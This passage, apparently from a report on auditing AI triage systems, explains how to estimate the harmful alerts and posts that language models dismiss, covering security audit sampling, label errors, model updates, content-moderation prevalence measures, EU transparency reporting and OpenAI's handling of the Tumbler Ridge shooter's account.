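The experts in the audit called more than half of the suspected misses abnormal, but they also called nearly a quarter of ordinary negative slides abnormal, even though laboratories had found only 2.6% of all smears abnormal. If that quarter were all false alarms and the experts made them at the same rate on the suspected misses, laboratories would have misread closer to 40% of the suspected misses.

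The experts also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.27 on the suspected misses and 0.14 on the other slides, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Macios and colleagues suggest that expectation played a part. The experts did not know which slides were suspect, but they knew the purpose of the study and might have expected many missed abnormalities. For the next round, the organisers chose experts by their results on a standard test set instead of by reputation.

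A triage team that mixes escalated alerts into its audit queue to hide the model's verdict can also use them, like the ordinary slides in Poland, to see how often auditors call benign alerts real. A second reader who doesn't know the first one's decision should confirm every apparent miss. This takes little work, because apparent misses are few, and it removes most of the false ones. If the second reader also wrongly flagged 1% of benign alerts, independently of the first, the ten false misses would fall to about 0.1. In practice the same odd-looking alert would often mislead both readers, so the reduction would be smaller.

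The second reader does not catch real cases that the first one overlooked, so the team has to estimate how many there are from seeded cases in the audit queue. If auditors catch 80% of the seeds, the team should divide its estimate of misses by 0.8, though the result is probably still too low.

Farahat's procedure for reading records would also suit audits of dismissed alerts. A language model following fixed instructions and a person each read the records and quoted the words that decided the question. They settled disagreements by a written rule. When a record did not contain the answer, Farahat marked it undetermined and calculated the results both ways. An auditor of dismissed alerts will meet many such records, because logs expire. In the Polish audit, some laboratories had already legally destroyed their negative slides and one refused to send any. An organisation that wants to audit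 dismissals should therefore keep the evidence for them as long as it does for escalated alerts.

### What a confirmed miss should trigger

When an auditor finds one of the 20 real cases in the example, the other 19 are still closed. The team first has to deal with the case the auditor found and check other alerts from the same account, machine or patient. Then it should search the dismissed alerts for others that the model closed for the same reason.

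US laboratory rules provide two examples of how far back to look. When control material (a sample with a known result) fails, the laboratory has to re-evaluate every patient result from that run and all those since the last acceptable run. When a patient has a serious cervical abnormality or cancer, the laboratory reviews all of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds an error that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. For a language model, a failed seed is like a failed control, so the team should look back to the last audit in which the model handled such seeds correctly. A discovered breach is more like a new diagnosis, so the team should search that attacker's whole history.

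The cost rule can determine how many similar dismissals to review after a miss. Suppose the model dismissed a real attack because a search for new administrator accounts found none, and 1,500 other dismissals share the same detection rule and the same empty search result. Reading them all at $30 each costs $45,000. If a miss costs $1 million, the review is worth doing when the chance of finding another attack that can still be stopped is above 4.5%. After one confirmed miss of this kind, the chance is probably higher than that.

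People should handle that type of alert while the search goes on. The team can return it to the model once somebody has explained the failure and the model has passed a new test on similar cases. If nobody can explain the failure, people should keep handling that type.

Some findings should end the model's authority altogether:

- The running score reaches 20, or whatever threshold the team fixed in advance.
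- Confirmed misses turn up in several unrelated types of alert, so that narrowing the list would not contain the problem.
- The model dismisses an alert on the reserved list, which means that the software meant to prevent this has failed.
- Auditors fall behind or fail too many seeds, so the organisation no longer knows how many real cases the model misses.

Before release, the team has to write down these rules and name the person who can stop the model. Otherwise, whoever is under pressure from the backlog will decide whether a miss counts.

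Stopping the model from dismissing alerts is also risky. A hospital can send slides back to pathologists if it still employs enough of them. A security team that used to open 40% of its alerts would go back to leaving 60% unread, and might miss more attacks than the faulty model did. The team could instead keep the model's ranking, have people read as far down the list as they can, and compare the result with the performance it measured before release. An organisation that cuts its reviewers to match the shorter queue can no longer stop the model, so organisations should keep enough trained staff to review the alerts that would be most harmful to miss.

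### When the model changes

An audit measures one combination of model, instructions and data, so a change to any of them makes the old count obsolete. A new model can ruin a good agent design, as it did AIDA's, and *REFINE*'s developers plan to retune its instructions. A new source of data brings alerts unlike any in the earlier samples.

Ruling out a false omission rate above 0.003% takes nearly 100,000 random checks of dismissed alerts with no misses, or almost two years at 1,000 checks a week. Few language models stay in service unchanged for that long, so routine audits alone will rarely prove that a model is within such a limit. They serve mainly to detect large failures.

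The organisation may not know that something has changed. Wang, who accessed the language model through its provider's service, points out that the same model name does not guarantee the same underlying software or the same answers later. A team can detect some of these changes by running the same few hundred stored alerts through the system every day. If verdicts shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the team should treat the model as new until it finds the reason.

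When the organisation knows about an update beforehand, it can reuse its evidence about the old version by running the new version in shadow on the same alerts. The two versions will agree on most dismissals, and the alerts that both dismiss can't contain more real cases than the old version's whole dismissed pool. The old version escalated the alerts that only the new version would dismiss, so people have already judged them.

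Suppose analysts estimate from audits that the old version missed 20 real cases among 100,000 dismissals. The new version would dismiss 99,000 of the same alerts and 2,000 others, and analysts review those 2,000 and find six real cases. The new version would then miss at most about 26, provided the old estimate was right and the analysts recognised every real case. This takes little review, but it works only for alerts that both versions receive, so it can't help with a new data source or a new type of alert.

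Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled device can describe its planned changes when it first applies to sell the device. The plan sets out what will change, how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, and how the changes could affect patients. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

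The approach suits updates that the maker can foresee, such as retraining an image classifier on pictures from more scanners. It works poorly for products built on a general language model, because the company selling the triage tool may not control when the model's developer replaces it and can hardly describe the effects in advance.

No such rule covers most security or moderation tools, but a buyer can put a similar plan in its contract. For the company in the earlier example, the contract could let the vendor correct the wording of instructions after a fixed set of tests. A new model version would need a shadow run beside the old one, and the weekly cap on dismissals would drop until the first audits came back. Any new type of alert would need the full sequence of tests, starting with a written claim.

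## Measuring misses in content moderation

An audit of dismissed alerts on a social media platform leaves out every harmful post that no filter flagged and no user reported, so the evaluator also has to sample from all posts.

Suppose users publish 1,000 harmful posts in a day. Filters and user reports flag 400 of them, and a language model dismisses 40 of those. The model's miss rate is 10%, but 640 harmful posts stay up, so the platform's miss rate is 64%. Even a perfect model would lower it only to 60%, because the other 600 posts were never flagged.

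Facebook's figures for hate speech show how wide this gap can be. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reported that the company's own systems had found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the number. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites documents made public by the former employee Frances Haugen, in which Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be true, because a platform that removes 50 of 1,000 hateful posts, and finds all but one or two of those 50 itself, has a "proactive rate" of about 97% and a miss rate of 95%. Meta acknowledged that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses, and pointed to prevalence instead.

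### Sampling views

Prevalence is the share of all views that land on violating content. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, staff estimate it by drawing a random sample of views and checking whether the post behind each one broke the rules. In the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Google's *Transparency Report* gives a similar measure for YouTube, the violative view rate, which excludes spam.

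Security teams can't easily copy this. A reviewer can often tell from a post whether it breaks a rule, but an hour of ordinary network traffic may contain an attack that nobody would recognise.

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives four reasons why people see harmful posts: the platform detects them too late, takes time to review them, wrongly clears them, or never detects them. The published prevalence percentage combines all four, so it isn't a miss rate and can't show how many harmful views came from a model's dismissals. The platform could find out by checking the history of each violating post in its sample to see whether anything had flagged it and who or what had cleared it.

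Views of policy-violating posts are rare, so a plain random sample finds few of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest finds more with the same number of labels by using scores from its existing harmful-content classifiers. A post's chance of entering the daily sample is proportional to its views multiplied by its score. Posts without a score yet get the day's median score, so new posts can still enter the sample.

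The estimate then has to undo the preference for high scores, as in any sample that checks some alerts more often than others. Because views are already part of the chance of selection, they cancel out, and each sampled post simply counts for one divided by its score:

prevalence = (sum of 1/score over violating posts in the sample) / (sum of 1/score over all posts in the sample)

Suppose the classifier gives every post a score of either 0.5 or 0.01, and the sample contains 1,000 posts.

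| Score | Posts in sample | Violating | Weight of each post | Weight of violating posts | Weight of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 70,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 31 | | 160 | 70,600 |

The estimated prevalence is 160 / 70,600, or 0.23%, although 3.1% of the sampled posts broke the rules. The one violating post with a low score contributes more to this estimate than the other 30 combined. If the labeller had missed it, the estimate would have been under 0.09%.

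Pinterest's method put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, the company can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. But relying too heavily on the classifier makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the scores to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than using them unchanged, because a few posts with tiny scores dominated the result.

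Sampling by views also makes sense only when harm grows with the audience. A nude picture probably does more harm if a million people see it than if ten do. But a threat against a classmate may have only three readers, including the classmate, and a sample of views would almost never contain it. Meta's figures also leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on the share of views that contain them. By the rule of three, a sample of 7,500 views with no violations supports a limit of 0.04%. On a platform with ten billion views a day, 0.04% would be four million violating views daily.

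Harm that falls on a few people can grow a lot without moving the average much. When Meta cut back its proactive enforcement against less severe violations in early 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta called a small increase. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that threats rose from 1,800 before the change to 7,600 after it, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. The comments counted included calls for lawmakers to be murdered. Angrier politics or more commenting could explain some of the rise, but it was not a small increase for the lawmakers targeted.

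### Errors in the labels

People used to label these samples, which made prevalence studies slow. Pinterest now has a language model do it at about 5% of the cost, and staff check some of its labels. As in an audit of dismissed alerts, the labeller's false alarms can inflate the estimate when real cases are rare. Write *v* for the true prevalence, *r* for the labeller's recall and *f* for the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. Then

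measured prevalence = *rv* + *f*(1 − *v*)

If 0.1% of views are violating, the labeller catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. The platform can solve the equation for *v* to correct this:

*v* = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The correction needs a very precise estimate of the false alarm rate, *f*. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check about 96,000 harmless posts. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected number and apply the correction when *f* reaches roughly a tenth of that number. They also tune the model's instructions to keep false alarms low, as long as recall stays acceptable.

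Changes in labelling can look like changes on the platform. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the same explanation for several increases a quarter earlier. If the new labels are more accurate, the earlier figures were too low.

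The rules also change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. Relaxing a rule would lower a platform's prevalence of violating content even if the same posts stayed up.

Language models add another difficulty if they both moderate posts and label the sample. Posts that both models overlook stay on the platform and don't count as violations, so measured prevalence is too low. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and it may well be right, but it had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the change in measurement. Pinterest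 keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. A platform that can't do this should have people label a random part of every sample without seeing the model's answer.

### Language models as first reviewers

By December 2025, Meta was already using language models to clear some posts from its review queues. It planned to move to newer models over the next few years and reduce human review of reported posts in areas that are easy to automate. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently performs better than current methods. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

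Comparing a model with experienced reviewers is a reasonable test of its dismissals if the reviewers don't see the model's verdict and the test includes enough violating posts. Meta (2026) reports that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. However, Meta has published neither the number of posts in these tests nor any miss rates. If the teams had caught 20% of the solicitation, the system would still miss 60%. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, which is a clear gain but also shows how many harmful items the earlier checks had been missing.

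Other companies use language models in narrower roles. Google has used them to review advertisements, and Pinterest uses one to measure harm, but it does not remove content. Pinterest's tests are still useful because they compare named models with people on the same posts, with policy specialists deciding the correct labels. The table shows how many percentage points each labeller was above or below a single trained, non-specialist reviewer.

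| Labeller | Recall, policy A | False alarm rate, policy A | Recall, policy B | False alarm rate, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

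On policy A, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 14 more of every 100 violating posts than one ordinary reviewer. On policy B it missed four more. A platform that tested the model only on policy B and then used it for both would have badly underestimated its misses. Part of the difference probably comes from the instructions, since the team had tuned the policy A instructions to avoid false alarms. Pinterest keeps the policy names and absolute recall figures confidential, so the table shows which labeller misses more but not how many violating posts each one misses. The models tested are also not the newest.

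### Languages, dialects and coded speech

Meta's new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures measure language coverage and do not include recall for any language. Recall may vary widely between languages, as Meta employees' complaints about moderation outside English suggest.

A global average would hardly reveal poor moderation in a small language. Suppose a language accounts for 0.5% of a platform's views, and 0.5% of those views are violating, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Worldwide prevalence would be 0.102%, which rounds to 0.1%. A uniform sample of 100,000 views would include about 500 in that language, of which two or three would be violating. Meta samples content in multiple languages but enforces its rules in many more, so it may not measure prevalence in some of them. To estimate misses in a small language,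 a platform has to sample it separately and employ people who speak it.

Misses are harder to measure in dialects, because the platform often doesn't know which dialect a post is in. A word that outsiders read as a slur may be friendly among the people who use it, and a threat in local idiom may look harmless to a reviewer from another country. If the reviewers who label the test posts make the same mistake as the model, the test will count that mistake as a correct answer. The platform should recruit some reviewers from the communities whose posts are in the test, and report how often they disagree with the other reviewers.

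People who understand a post equally well sometimes still disagree about it because the rule is unclear. Pinterest's specialists usually find that the labelling model's false alarms are borderline posts rather than innocent ones. An evaluator can report the miss rate with and without borderline posts, as with disputed melanomas.

People also avoid moderation by using misspellings, emoji or code words that regular readers understand. A new code word tends to get a low classifier score, so a sample like Pinterest's rarely includes posts that use it, and gives them a large weight when it does, like the single low-scoring post in the example. The estimate is sound only if the labeller recognises the code; otherwise the post counts as harmless. Testing on old posts can't reveal this problem. Teams need to keep collecting new expressions from reports, specialists and communities that encounter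 them, and have adversarial testers rewrite known violating posts until the model clears them.

### What the law requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. Very large platforms, with more than 45 million users in the EU, report twice a year. The European Commission says reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a common template, with a section on automated moderation and its accuracy. The first reports using the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026.

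According to TikTok's report for that period, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved accurate (Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). Both percentages cover only posts that TikTok acted on. If its software removed 1,000 posts, 976 of them correctly, and left another 976 violating posts up, its accuracy would still be 97.6%, but it would have missed half of the violations.

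Successful appeals are an even weaker measure of error. Over two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) puts that at 30% of the 165 million appeals that users made through the platforms' own procedures. These appeals mostly come from people who lost a post or an account. Someone whose harmful post stays up has no reason to appeal, so an error rate based on appeals undercounts misses, the same fault as in recall calculated only from checked alerts.

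Meta's measure of precision is better than a count of appeals, because staff check a sample of removed posts to see whether each removal was right (Meta's *Precision*). By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. But precision doesn't measure misses either, and a company can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta did something close to this in 2025, when it required its systems to be more confident before removing a post. Its mistakes in the United States then fell by half. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, so the extra misses may have been few.

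The Act also created a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision that affects a user, with the reason. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million of these records, which eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. A dismissed alert restricts nobody, so it normally leaves no record, and one of the largest public datasets on moderation contains almost nothing about misses as a result.

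The database's records of removals are also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at all eight platforms. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the half-year was 30.9 days. Earlier research had found that X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own reports but did not mark the matching decisions in the database as fully automated. Outsiders can't calculate a machine's error rate if they can't reliably establish which decisions it made.

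The Act does leave one partial way to measure misses, because people who report a post can appeal when the platform leaves it up. A platform could publish how often those appeals succeed, separately for dismissals by a model and by a person. The figures would at least describe dismissals, though only those that someone appealed.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 allows the regulator, Ofcom, to recommend automated detection in its codes of practice. Ofcom must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is, and its codes can't recommend such tools for private messages. Effectiveness is the condition closest to a limit on misses. To demonstrate it, a platform would need a random sample of the posts that the tool had not flagged.

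### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, DW reports. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. In June 2025 an automated system, which the letter doesn't describe further, sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but didn't refer it because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. OpenAI had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm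 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The federal police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting.

The automated system correctly escalated the account to human reviewers. A test of that system would therefore count the account as caught, and an audit of dismissed alerts would not have included it. The failure came later, when a reviewer applied a threshold that the case did not meet. An audit should therefore also follow a sample of escalated alerts through to the reviewers' final decisions.

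O'Leary's letter also describes a detection failure. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but the company learned of the attacker's second account only after the police had publicly named the attacker.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria to cover a user who poses a risk of imminent violence but never discusses the target, means and timing in a conversation. O’Leary writes that the company would refer the account under the new criteria. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)). Much of the public account of what its reviewers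 saw and decided therefore comes from the company.

The cost rule suggests that the old threshold was too high. A needless referral exposes someone's private conversations and may bring armed police to their door. But suppose a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral, and the police can prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about. Referring an account then does more good than harm whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. A reviewer who waits for credible and imminent planning needs much stronger evidence than that.

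The same rule limits how far the threshold should fall. If only one in 10,000 accounts banned for violent content belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would report 9,999 people who planned nothing to the police for every attacker. OpenAI has not published how many more accounts it would refer under the new criteria. It says it would refer this one, but that is weak evidence that the criteria work, because the people who revised them could learn from this case, and everyone knew its outcome by the time of the letter. A fairer test would give reviewers the files of past attackers mixed with many similar accounts that led to no violence, after removing anything that reveals the outcome. It would count the attackers they failed to refer and the harmless people they referred.
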